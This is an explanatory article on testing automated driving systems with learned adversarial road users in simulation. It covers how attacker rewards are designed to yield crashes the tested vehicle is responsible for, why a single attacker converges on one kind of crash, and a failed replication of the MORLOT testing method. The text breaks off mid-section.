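# Multi-agent adversarial testing of driving systems: local optima and premature convergence in learned attackers

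## What it means to test a driving system with learned attackers

An automated driving system is the set of sensors and software that drives a car in place of a person. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design as four modules in sequence. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar. Perception locates lanes, cars and pedestrians. Planning predicts how the cars and pedestrians will move and picks a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering and braking. Some systems replace everything after the sensors with a single neural network. A mistake in any module can cause a crash, and testing the whole system mostly means constructing traffic situations that expose such mistakes.

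One way to test a driving system is to let another road user in a simulation learn, by trial and error, how to make the system fail. This road user is the attacker, and the car the system controls is the tested vehicle, which many papers call the ego vehicle or the defender. Learned attackers can be good at producing crashes, but a single attacker often settles on one kind of crash and repeats it. Using several attackers is one proposed remedy.

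### Why testers do not wait for failures on the road

Serious crashes are very rare per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that showing how rarely automated cars kill or injure people would take at least hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and in some cases hundreds of billions.

If a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, its probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is no worse than 1.09 per 100 million, n has to be large enough to push that probability below 5% when p is 1.09 per 100 million. This takes about 275 million miles without a fatal crash, the RAND figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. The threshold is close to the 2025 American death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, given in the U.S. Department of Transportation's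 *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). Showing that automated cars are safer than human drivers takes many more miles. *AdvFuzz* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of 11 billion miles to show, at 95% confidence, that they are 20% safer.

A large fleet can now cover the smaller of these distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. But the cars were already carrying the public when they drove those miles. The calculation also assumes an unchanged system with a fixed crash rate, so a developer who rewrites the planning module cannot simply count the miles driven before the change.

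Lesser crashes are more frequent, though still too rare for debugging. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or one in roughly 780,000. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, use "curse of rarity" for the general problem that dangerous events are rare and scattered among situations that vary in a great many ways. Near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing, according to the University of Michigan (2026), where Liu's group trains driving systems on both. Near misses are also useful to an attacker, because they show which behaviour comes close to causing a crash.

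### The simulator, the tested vehicle and the attacker

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the general form of such a test. A simulator tracks the state of the scene and updates it in small time steps. At each step, the driving system receives its observations and controls the tested vehicle, while the attacker introduces a disturbance. The tester defines a safety property beforehand, such as "the test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians", and a run that violates it counts as a failure. Disturbances can include sensor noise and weather, according to a Stanford AI Lab blog post. When the attacker is a car, the disturbances are mainly its own steering and speed.

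The test treats the driving system as a black box and needs only to observe its behaviour. Methods that use the system's internals can sometimes prove that no failure exists, but they do not scale to the large neural networks in modern cars. Black-box search scales much better and can find failures, but it can almost never prove that none exist.

To train an attacker, researchers usually write the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. A car approaches a crosswalk on a two-lane road at about 25 miles an hour, and the attacker, a pedestrian near the edge of the road, starts to cross at walking pace.

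The *state* describes the scene at one moment, here the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. The *action* is what the attacker does next. Here it is six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions, plus four errors that the test adds to the car's measurements of the pedestrian. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

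The *reward* is a score for each step, and Koren and colleagues built it from three cases:

- While the run continues, the attacker loses log(1 + M), where M measures how far its action departs from ordinary pedestrian behaviour. Walking normally costs nothing.
- A collision scores 0.
- If time runs out without a collision, the attacker loses 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the pedestrian and the car.

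A run that ends three metres from the car therefore scores −13,000 on its last step, and one that ends a metre away scores −11,000. Neither run ends in a crash, but the learning algorithm can use the difference in scores to move towards attacks that end closer to the car.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards counting slightly less. It equals r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ was 0.99 in this experiment. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the attacker observes to what it does. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

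In this experiment the training worked. The tested vehicle responded only to pedestrians already in the road, and the attacker found collisions that exploited this. Koren and colleagues had built that driver model themselves and knew it to be unsafe, so the result shows that the method can find a weakness of a known kind in a very simple scene. (Their method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely failure; a later variant adds a reward for crashes unlike the earlier ones.)

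### How a policy improves

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and the best available actions afterwards. After every step, the algorithm moves its old estimate towards a target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. Suppose the attacker is a car, and braking in front of the tested vehicle leads to a collision. The estimate for braking rises first, and later updates raise the estimates for the moves that put the attacker in front. The attacker takes a random action with a small probability ε, so that it keeps trying alternatives, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The deep Q-network, or DQN, stores the estimates in a neural network and reuses old experience many times, which reduces the amount of simulation needed. It needs a short list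 of actions, such as "change lane left" or "brake", and cannot handle continuous steering angles.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network outputs a probability distribution over actions, such as the mean and spread of an acceleration, from which the attacker draws its action. After a batch of runs, the algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to a higher return than the policy usually gets from that state, and makes the others less likely. This handles continuous actions well, but the estimates are noisy and the basic method has to discard its data after each update, so it can need many simulations. Koren and colleagues found that batches smaller than 4,000 gave too much variance. They used a variant that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a popular later method with the same aim. *Adversarial Agent Behavior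 Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses PPO to train attackers that replace rule-based traffic. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches by training one network for the policy and another for the value estimates.

### Attacks planned in advance and attacks that react

Much of the testing literature searches for a good script instead of using a learned policy. In *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026), a testing platform that connects 12 driving systems to a common simulator, another car's lane change is a list of waypoints fixed before the run. An evolutionary algorithm, such as a genetic algorithm, randomly alters a population of such scenarios, simulates them, scores each one (by the smallest distance between the cars, for example) and keeps the promising ones for further alteration.

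Scripts are practical because the search needs only a score at the end of each run, not access to the simulator's state along the way. But a scripted car follows its waypoints whatever the tested vehicle does. If the tested vehicle brakes a second earlier than in the last run, the scripted car cuts into empty road. The number of possible scripts also grows exponentially with the length of the run. A trained policy chooses each action from the current state, so it can adjust to the early braking, and it handles long runs and random variation better. However, Corso and colleagues write that reinforcement learning requires a lot of simulation and that its training procedures are complex and sometimes brittle.

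Other cars can react to the tested vehicle without learning. AdvFuzz controls them with a hand-written decision tree. For example, a car changes lane to the left if the tested vehicle is alongside on the left, and slows down if it is behind. A genetic algorithm chooses only the starting conditions, such as positions and weather. In 12 hours of testing against the Apollo driving system, AdvFuzz found about three times as many violations as the four methods it was compared with. The tested vehicle caused 87% of them, more than seven times the share for the other methods. Reaction does not explain all of this improvement, because the decision tree also kept the other cars from driving recklessly. That matters because in an earlier study that AdvFuzz cites, all 1,109 generated crashes were the fault of the other vehicles. Learned attackers need another source of restraint, often a reward function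 that penalizes unfair crashes.

### Failure types, local optima and coverage

A *failure type* is a class of failures with a common cause or course of events, such as crashes during the tested vehicle's left lane change. The *violation rate* is the share of simulation runs that end in a failure of any type. *Coverage* is the share of the known or possible failure types that a search has found. If a driving system has five known failure types and an attacker causes a crash in 900 of 1,000 runs, always during the left lane change, the attacker's violation rate is 90% and its coverage is 20%.

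(Corso and colleagues use "coverage" in a different sense, for how thoroughly the tests fill the space of possible disturbances or states. A search can do well on that measure and still miss a fault that occupies a small corner of the space.)

A *local optimum* is a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would score higher. An attacker that has learned to clip the tested vehicle's rear corner may be at a local optimum, because every slight variation misses and the better attack, from the oncoming lane, would require it to unlearn most of what it does. Corso and colleagues expect realistic problems to have many local optima and recommend algorithms that can escape them.

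*Premature convergence* is a term from evolutionary search, where a population of candidates can become nearly identical before it has reached a good solution. For attackers, it means that the search stops trying new behaviour before it has found better or different solutions. An attacker may reach the highest possible return and still have found only one of five faults, because an ordinary reward gives no extra credit for a second kind of crash. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) makes the same criticism of fault-finding methods in general: they often end up with just one failure, for example the likeliest or the worst.

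### Finding faults and estimating a crash rate

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) divides safety validation into the usual three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Learned attackers can do the first and, with a suitable reward, the second. Their violation rate does not estimate the probability of failure. The 90% in the example above applies to traffic in which another driver has trained for thousands of runs to cause a crash, while ordinary traffic may produce the same manoeuvre once in many millions of miles.

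A statistical correction called importance sampling can sometimes estimate the failure rate in real traffic from an attacker's test runs. It weights each failure by p/q, where p is the probability of that course of events in real traffic and q is its probability under the test. The method requires q to be above zero wherever a real failure could occur. An attacker that has converged on one crash gives other crashes almost no probability, so no practical number of its runs would yield a reliable estimate. A search that finds no failures also does not establish that the system is safe, and the Stanford AI Lab considers it an open problem how much confidence to draw from such a result.

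### Three arrangements called "multi-agent"

Papers use "multi-agent testing" to mean at least three arrangements of attackers, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

A single policy can control all the attackers. In Koren and colleagues' two-pedestrian scene, one network sets twelve numbers, instead of six for one pedestrian, and receives one reward. This is still a single-agent learning problem with a larger set of actions, and the policy can settle on one crash just as a lone attacker can. To keep the problem manageable, the Stanford AI Lab describes solving a small problem for each attacker paired with the tested vehicle, combining the solutions with a neural network, and refining the result in the full scene.

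When a scene contains several learned attackers, each has its own policy and learns while the others are learning too. If they train for a common reward, they form an *attacker team*. A team can produce crashes that no member could cause alone, for example when one car blocks the adjacent lane and another brakes ahead. Training is difficult because each attacker's partners keep changing their behaviour, so what worked a thousand runs ago may no longer work. Learners can also have opposed rewards and compete.

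In an *attacker ensemble*, the tester trains several attackers in separate runs, one at a time or in parallel, against the same driving system and pools the failures they find. Each member can be a single attacker or a team. Members never share a scene, so an ensemble doesn't make any new kind of crash possible within a scene. It gives the search several chances to find different strategies, but whether the attackers converge on different ones depends on how their starting points and rewards differ.

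Multi-agent testing can also mean running the same driving system in several cars at once, which has nothing to do with attackers. Cheng and colleagues call this "multi-AV" testing, and they report a deadlock among three such cars that no test with a single tested vehicle could have revealed.

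## Setting the attacker's reward so that it finds the driving system's own mistakes

The easiest way for an attacker to make the tested vehicle crash is to drive into it. Ramming works against good and bad driving systems alike, so developers learn almost nothing from the resulting crashes. They need *responsible failures*, which the tested vehicle caused or could have avoided. An attacker learns whatever behavior raises its reward, so the tester has to ensure that ramming does not raise it.

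### Why an opposed reward leads to ramming

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained attackers against a car trying to move into the left lane. The attackers were three other cars, one ahead of the tested car in its own lane and two in the left lane, all controlled by a single policy. They could accelerate and brake but not steer.

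The obvious reward for such attackers is the tested vehicle's own reward with the sign reversed:

r_adv = −r_ego

Here r_ego was 100 for a completed lane change, −50 for a collision, and a tenth of the tested vehicle's speed on all other steps. With the sign reversed, the attackers gain 50 from any collision, lose 100 if the lane change succeeds, and lose about 1 point per step while the vehicle drives at 10 metres per second.

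The attackers earn the same 50 points whether the tested vehicle swerves into a car that was already there or the car behind speeds up and hits it. But a swerve requires the driving system to make a mistake, and a good system makes few. Ramming is possible in almost every run, and it ends the run sooner, so the attackers lose fewer points to the per-step penalty. Ramming is therefore likely to be the best policy under this reward, not just a local optimum, so more exploration would not help.

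Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, noted that purely adversarial training often produces obvious and trivial failures. Wachi also rewarded the attackers for reaching their own destinations, and gave the reward for the tested vehicle's failure only to attackers that had contributed to it.

Reducing the reward for ramming may not be enough to make the attacker try other strategies. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker receives 1 point if only the tested vehicle crashes, 0.5 if both crash, and −1 if only the attacker does. An attacker that can ram the tested vehicle in nearly every run therefore averages about 0.5 points per run. Luring the tested vehicle into another obstacle earns more on average only if it works more than half the time.

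*Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) rewards the attacker for luring the tested vehicle into a crash that is the tested vehicle's fault, and penalizes the attacker for crashes that are its own fault. This removes the incentive to ram, provided the tester has a sound rule for assigning blame.

### A penalty for breaking traffic rules

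Chen and colleagues used traffic law as the rule. They added a second term to the opposed reward:

r_adv = −r_ego + β · r_rule

The term r_rule is −50 if the attackers break a traffic rule and 0 otherwise, and β weights this penalty. A legal crash earns 50 points whatever the value of β. If the penalty applies once in a run, an illegal ramming earns 50 − 5 = 45 points with β = 0.1, almost as much as a legal crash, and nothing with β = 1.

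The experiment's results were consistent with this arithmetic. At β = 0.1 the crash rate was very high, and the car behind learned to accelerate suddenly into the tested vehicle, even though the car behind would be at fault. The crash rate fell as β rose. At β = 1 the attackers often blocked the lane change instead of causing a crash, which also improved their reward because they avoided losing 100 points.

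Chen and colleagues settled on β = 1 because the attackers then seemed neither too aggressive nor too conservative, and they wrote that the reward deserved a more thorough study. They did not sort the crashes by responsibility, so the falling crash rate does not show how many of the lost crashes were worth keeping. (They went on to train 100 such attackers for each driving system, to collect different local optima.)

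Whether the attacker obeyed traffic rules also doesn't always determine who is responsible for a collision. An attacker can brake hard legally and still leave the tested vehicle no chance to stop. It can also run a red light so far ahead of the tested vehicle that any attentive driver would have slowed down in time.

### The Hazard Arbitration Reward

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, replaced traffic law with a short list of forbidden manoeuvres. Their method, STARS, trains several attackers in one scene. Each attacker's reward is the sum of two terms, R_HAR = R_C + P_agg:

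- R_C is 10 if the tested vehicle collides with another vehicle, and 0 otherwise.
- P_agg is −10.5 on any step in which the attacker changes lane or accelerates or brakes beyond a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

If an attacker changes lane once and the tested vehicle then crashes, the attacker gets a total reward of 10 − 10.5 = −0.5, which is less than the 0 it would get for doing nothing. If the attacker stays in its lane and drives gently, the same crash earns the full 10. Discounting makes the lane change even less attractive, because the penalty comes before the crash. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 20 steps later is worth 8.2, and the total is −2.3.

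The margin is thin, however. Liu and colleagues also gave the attackers a small reward for distance to speed up training. If this added more than half a point to an undiscounted run, a crash set up by a lane change would be profitable again. (Rewards for closeness can mislead an attacker in other ways too.)

The penalty discourages unfair cut-ins, as intended. In these, an attacker swerves into the tested vehicle's path and leaves it no time to react. The driving system was clearly at fault in one crash that STARS found, in which two attackers merely drove in front of and beside the tested vehicle, and it crashed while trying to overtake between them.

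But the penalty is the same for every lane change, however much room the attacker leaves. Suppose a driving system has a fault in how it tracks cars entering its lane, and fails to brake even when one moves in 40 metres ahead. An attacker could expose the fault only by changing lane, and the penalty for that is larger than the reward for a crash. Training would teach the attacker to avoid changing lane, so the tester would see no failures of this type and might conclude that there were none.

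The formula also rewards some unfair crashes. An attacker that gradually catches up with the tested vehicle and hits it from behind earns 10 points, because it has not changed lane or accelerated hard.

### Paying for a cut-in only if it leaves enough room

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, judge a cut-in by the gap it leaves. The attacker has to start the manoeuvre at a safe distance, which they compute for two cars in the same lane as

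d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²) / 2b + v_f · τ + d_min

where v_f is the speed of the following car, v_l that of the car ahead, b the braking rate of both (5 m/s²), τ the reaction time (0.2 seconds) and d_min a margin of 5 metres. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 10 metres. If the attacker cuts in at 20 m/s, it rises to 32.5 metres.

The attacker earns 30 points for a crash that follows a cut-in or braking manoeuvre respecting this distance. If the manoeuvre violates the distance, the attacker gets no bonus for the crash and receives a penalty proportional to the violation. The rules also exclude crashes in which the attacker accelerates into the tested vehicle from behind.

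The table applies the four rewards to the same crashes, without the terms for speed and closeness. The results depend on the assumption that ramming and a close cut-in each break a traffic rule.

| Crash | Opposed reward | Rule penalty, β = 1 | Hazard Arbitration Reward | Dynasto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker accelerates hard into the back of the tested vehicle | 50 | 0 | −0.5 or less | no bonus |
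| Attacker cuts in too close, and the tested vehicle hits it | 50 | 0 | −0.5 | no bonus |
| Attacker cuts in at a safe distance, and the tested vehicle fails to brake | 50 | 50 | −0.5 | 30 |
| Tested vehicle changes lane into an attacker that is holding its lane and speed | 50 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

Humeniuk and colleagues compared their attacker with one rewarded for every crash, on a simulated two-lane highway and with the same budget. Their attacker found more distinct valid failures in both driving systems they tested. Even a genetic algorithm that evolved fixed sequences of actions did better than the attacker rewarded for every crash. The comparison favours their method somewhat, since they counted failures by the same rules they had built into the reward. Still, it suggests that a tester cannot simply train on all crashes and discard the unfair ones later, because by then the attacker has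 used much of its budget on them.

### Would a careful driver have avoided the crash?

A safe-distance formula judges the attacker's manoeuvre. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, judge the tested vehicle's response instead, by replaying the crash with a different driver. They keep the attacker's trajectory exactly as it was and let a model of a careful driver control the tested vehicle's speed. The crash counts against the driving system if two conditions hold:

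collision with the driving system = 1 and collision with the careful driver = 0

Their main model of a careful driver comes from UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems. This driver reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s². At 15 m/s, the car covers about 11 metres before the driver reacts and at least another 19 while braking. If a stationary car suddenly appears 25 metres ahead, the careful driver hits it too, so the crash does not count. Ramming from behind does not count either, because the careful driver does not brake for a car behind and the replay ends in the same crash.

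By this standard, 88.7% of the 408 crashes that the CARS method produced in urban scenes were avoidable. For three other ways of generating crashes, the figures were 7%, 21% and 45%, although the 45% is 13 of only about 29 crashes. The results depend a good deal on the choice of careful driver. The share for CARS was 79.7% under a Japanese model and 97.1% under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal safe-distance rules. Under all three standards, 73.8% of the crashes were avoidable.

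The careful driver can only brake, so steering might have avoided some of the remaining crashes. The 88.7% is therefore a lower bound on the share that some driver could have avoided. The lack of steering also helps explain why the figure fell to 57.5% at roundabouts, where many conflicts come from the side. However, the attacker does not react in the replay. A learned attacker might have adjusted to the earlier braking and caused a crash anyway, so "avoidable" here means avoidable against one fixed trajectory.

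The CARS training reward gives the attacker points for approaching the tested vehicle and for hitting it, but has no term for responsibility. The replay comes afterwards. The attacker seems to be restrained largely because it started as a generative model trained on recorded traffic, which Xiao and colleagues then refined by reinforcement learning. When they gave the model a simpler output that could represent only one kind of movement at a time, the share of avoidable crashes fell to 45.2% and physically implausible driving became much more common.

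### Which vehicle should attack

The choice of attacker also affects how fair the attack can be. A car already closing on the tested vehicle can create a conflict through ordinary driving, while one 80 metres behind has to do something extreme.

Many methods choose the attacker at the start of the run, but that car may later turn off or fall behind while another moves into a better position. CARS therefore scores every surrounding car at each step on 13 features, such as its distance, closing speed and time to collision, and a classifier estimates how likely each car is to be the relevant threat. If a different car ranks highest for five steps in a row (half a second), it becomes the attacker. The delay prevents the role from switching between cars whenever their scores briefly cross.

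The attacker changed in 12–16% of runs. Xiao and colleagues did not isolate the effect of switching on the share of avoidable crashes, so it is unclear how much of their result depends on switching.

With several attackers in a scene, it can also be hard to tell which of them caused the crash. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *KG-ASG*, allow only one car, the primary attacker, to hit the tested vehicle. Up to two support vehicles may block its escape routes but may not touch it. A language model that they trained on types of collision helps to assign the roles, and the method discards any scenario that breaks the rule:

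number of attackers that hit the tested vehicle ≤ 1, and number of support vehicles that hit it = 0

Crashes involving several attackers fell to zero, and the primary attacker produced a valid crash in 92.2% of scenarios. In these tests, the tested vehicle followed a recorded drive and could not react, so the figures show that the attackers keep to their roles, not that a driving system made mistakes. The rule establishes which car made contact, but not who was at fault. The method also discards scenarios in which the tested vehicle swerves away from the primary attacker and hits a blocking car that it should have seen, so it can miss the driving system's own mistakes. The STARS crash between two attackers could be one of these scenarios.

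### Searching at the edge of what is avoidable

A crash that a careful driver would easily have avoided points to a gross fault. More subtle faults may appear only when the situation is hard but still solvable. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, direct the search to this region by turning fairness into a constraint:

maximise J_φ subject to J_σ ≥ ε

J_φ is the discounted sum of a danger score φ, which a small neural network learns from collisions and near misses. J_σ is the same sum for a feasibility score σ, and ε is the safety margin the tester requires.

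The feasibility score compares the space the cars would need to avoid each other with the space they have. Let x be the fraction of the required distance that is missing lengthwise, and y the fraction missing sideways, after allowing for a swerve. Then

σ = 1 − √(x² + y²)

If the distance is 30% short lengthwise and 40% short sideways, σ is 0.5. If the shortfalls are 60% and 80%, σ is 0, the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes. Under this model, no combination of braking and steering would prevent the crash if σ is below 0.

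Ruan and colleagues enforce the margin at each step. If σ is below ε on the current or next step, training adjusts the attacker's action only to restore feasibility; otherwise, only to increase danger. With a penalty averaged over the whole run, the attacker could offset a few impossible moments with many easy ones, and the crash may become certain in those impossible moments.

On SafeBench, a set of standard test scenes, 89.3% of ScenePilot's runs ended in a crash, against 83.1% for ChatScene, the strongest of seven rival methods. Ruan and colleagues kept the ten most dangerous runs on each route, so the figure is a crash rate for selected scenarios, not for the attacker's average run. ScenePilot also spent less time than ChatScene in physically impossible situations before the crash.

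Both scores contributed. In the red-light scene, the crash rate was 37% when only the risk signal limited the attacker, 75% with only the feasibility limit, and 93% with the full method. The full method also reached about twice as many combinations of danger and feasibility, which suggests a broader search, although crashes with different scores can still have the same cause.

ScenePilot and CARS use different standards of avoidability. ScenePilot assumes a driver who reacts instantly, which no person can do, but it limits the tested vehicle's braking to 3 m/s², half of what the careful driver in the UN regulation may use. A crash can therefore be avoidable by one standard and unavoidable by the other, so testers should report which one they used.

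### Fairness against breadth

The tester has to choose how much unfair driving to allow from the attacker. A strict rule produces crashes that a developer can act on, but it keeps the attacker from exploring some situations where the driving system may have real faults. A looser rule allows those situations but also produces many crashes that are the attacker's fault, and if it is loose enough, the attacker goes back to ramming.

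ScenePilot found far fewer crashes as the rule tightened. During training, 37.6% of runs ended in a crash when the margin ε was between 0 and 0.1, 25.8% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2, and 10.7% when it was between 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.35 there were no crashes, so a tester who used only this strictest setting would have found none. These rates do not measure how many types of failure disappeared as the margin increased.

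Real drivers do cut in too close, and a driving system should respond well even when it cannot prevent the crash. If it does not brake at all, it has a fault that makes the impact worse. A test that counts only crashes a careful driver would have avoided discards this one, because the careful driver would have crashed too. Testers who care about such faults need a separate measure, such as the speed at impact.

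One option is to make the choice adjustable. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) subtracts 1 point from the attacker's reward for a collision at low intensity and adds 1 point at high intensity. The low setting favours attackers that pressure the tested vehicle without contact, while the high setting allows for crashes. ScenePilot's margin can serve the same purpose, since its training cycles through eight values of ε.

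For most tests, it makes sense to use the reward to exclude plain ramming, then replay the doubtful cases, preferably with more than one model of a careful driver. A developer looking for bugs can start with a loose rule and sort through the results, but someone preparing evidence for a regulator needs the strict rule. They should also list the manoeuvres the reward discouraged, because an absence of failures there is very little evidence of safety.

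## Why one learned attacker settles early on one kind of crash

Even with a reward that rules out ramming, an attacker can spend nearly all of its training on a single kind of crash. This has two separate causes, although papers often attribute it to poor exploration alone. The objective gives no extra reward for finding a second type of failure, and the search can stop at an attack that is not even the best one available. Better exploration can fix the search problem but not the objective.

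### Expected return gives no credit for variety

Suppose an attacker chooses one of three manoeuvres in each run. Cutting in causes a crash with probability 0.6, braking hard causes one with probability 0.5, and hanging back never causes one. The two kinds of crash come from different faults in the driving system, so the tester wants to see both. The attacker scores 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

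An attacker that always cuts in causes a crash in 60% of its runs, while one that alternates between cutting in and braking causes a crash in 55%. The attacker that only cuts in has the higher expected return, although it reveals one fault and the alternating attacker reveals two.

A policy-gradient attacker gets there gradually. Its policy holds a number z for each manoeuvre and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

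p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k)

The derivative of the expected return with respect to z_i is

p_i · (r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the manoeuvre's crash probability and r̄ is the average crash rate of the current policy. If the attacker starts by choosing each manoeuvre a third of the time, r̄ is 0.367 and the components are:

- cutting in: ⅓ × (0.6 − 0.367) = +0.078
- braking: ⅓ × (0.5 − 0.367) = +0.044
- hanging back: ⅓ × (0 − 0.367) = −0.122

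At first, the attacker uses both attacks more often and hangs back less. Cutting in increases faster than braking, which raises the average crash rate. After 11 updates with a step size of 1, the average passes 0.5. Braking is now worse than average, so every later update lowers its z.

| Updates | Cutting in | Braking | Hanging back | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 37% |
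| 10 | 54% | 34% | 11% | 50% |
| 50 | 88% | 10% | 2% | 58% |
| 100 | 95% | 4% | 1% | 59% |

This result is not caused by poor exploration, since the calculation uses exact gradients and the attacker tried all three manoeuvres equally often at the start. A deep Q-network converges on the same behaviour more abruptly. Once it has estimated the values at 0.6 and 0.5, it cuts in every time except when it explores at random.

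The tester can still recover the braking fault by saving crashes from both training and the finished policy. With 20 runs per update, the first ten updates would produce about 36 braking crashes. But this works only for attacks that are easy to find by chance. If the braking attack needed a long and precise sequence of actions, the attacker would have to learn it through repeated attempts, which the objective does not encourage.

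### Can the objective be changed?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the narrowing to the factor p_i in the gradient, which gives a larger update to an outcome that is already common. Suppose cutting in and braking each had a crash probability of 0.6, and the attacker cut in 40% of the time and braked 30% of the time. The gradient components would be +0.072 for cutting in and +0.054 for braking, so cutting in would increase its lead even though both attacks are equally likely to cause a crash.

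In one experiment, a learner was trained on a small grid with two goals of equal reward. It could reach one goal by 35 paths and the other by only 7. It found both early in training, but by the end nearly 100% of its runs went to the goal with more paths. An attacker could similarly settle on one kind of crash if many different sequences of steering and braking lead to it, while another kind needs a particular sequence.

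Maximizing expected return does not always force this collapse, so Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call it inevitable whatever the exploration strategy. When only two equally good attacks remain, neither is better than average, so the objective favors neither and the exact gradient is zero. Random variation between batches can still push the attacker toward one of them.

Adding an entropy bonus to the objective, a common technique, also prevents complete collapse in the three-manoeuvre example. The bonus adds τ times the policy's randomness to the return, so the best policy chooses manoeuvre i with probability proportional to exp(r_i/τ). With τ = 0.1, the attacker would cut in 73% of the time and brake 27% of the time. But the bonus usually rewards variety in individual actions, and an attacker can vary its steering a great deal while exposing the same fault. In the grid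 experiment, the learner collapsed despite having an entropy bonus.

As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing the reward for each outcome by how often that outcome occurs. The factor p_i then cancels, and training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the example, the attacker would cut in 55% of the time and brake 45% of the time. On three puzzle tasks for language models with many valid answers, the method raised the share of valid answers found from 16% to 44% on the first, from 32% to 90% on the second and from 10% to 61% on the third.

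The method was not tried on driving, where it would be harder to use. The tester would need a list of failure types, or a way of recognising them, before training starts, because the method counts how often each one occurs. It also assumes that the reward comes only at the end of a run, while many attackers receive a reward at every step. It does not apply directly to actor-critic methods, including the usual form of PPO.

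### How the search stops too early

An attacker learns from the runs it chooses to make. Suppose it starts out braking 90% of the time and cutting in or hanging back 5% of the time each, and that these actions cause crashes in 50%, 60% and 0% of runs, respectively. The average crash rate is then 0.48. Each action's component of the update is its probability times the difference between its crash rate and this average, which gives +0.018 for braking and +0.006 for cutting in. The update therefore strengthens braking three times as much as cutting in, even though cutting in causes crashes more often.

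With exact gradients, the attacker would still eventually learn to cut in. In practice, it has to estimate the gradient from its own runs. In a batch of 20, it would cut in once on average, and 36% of batches would contain no cut-ins. If the training budget runs out during this phase, the tester gets an attacker that brakes, with no sign that a better attack exists. This is premature convergence in the strict sense, and more exploration would help.

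Most Q-learning attackers explore less as training goes on. Humeniuk and colleagues, for example, let their attacker choose among five actions and cut the share of random choices from 100% to 5% over the first fifth of training. Suppose a new attack requires three particular actions in a row, none of which the current policy would choose. With fully random actions, the attacker tries the sequence once in 125 attempts. With 5% random actions, the chance of each required action is 0.05/5 = 0.01, and the attacker tries the sequence once in a million attempts. After the first fifth of training, it is very unlikely to discover an attack that differs from its current policy for more than a step or two.

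The attacker can also lose its early experience. A deep Q-network learns from a buffer of past steps, and when the buffer is full, new steps replace the oldest. A small buffer soon contains little except steps from the attacker's current strategy. Humeniuk and colleagues used a buffer with room for 150,000 steps, more than their attacker took in its whole training, so the early steps at least stayed in the buffer.

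### MORLOT and the random baseline

The most informative evidence on these problems comes from a failed replication. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2023) introduced MORLOT and reported that it beat random testing. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment and found no difference between MORLOT and random testing.

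Both groups tested TransFuser, a neural network that drives from camera and lidar data and had topped the public ranking for the CARLA driving simulator. The three test routes were a straight road, a left turn and a right turn, each with a car ahead and a pedestrian. At every simulation step, the attacker chose one of 17 small changes, such as slightly more throttle for the car ahead, a different pedestrian speed, or more fog. Only four of the 17 changes affected the car ahead.

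The aim was to make TransFuser violate six requirements: keep its lane, avoid the car ahead, avoid the pedestrian, avoid fixed objects, finish the route and obey traffic rules. MORLOT kept a separate table of Q-values for each requirement. At each step, it used the table for the unviolated requirement that had given the highest reward on the previous step.

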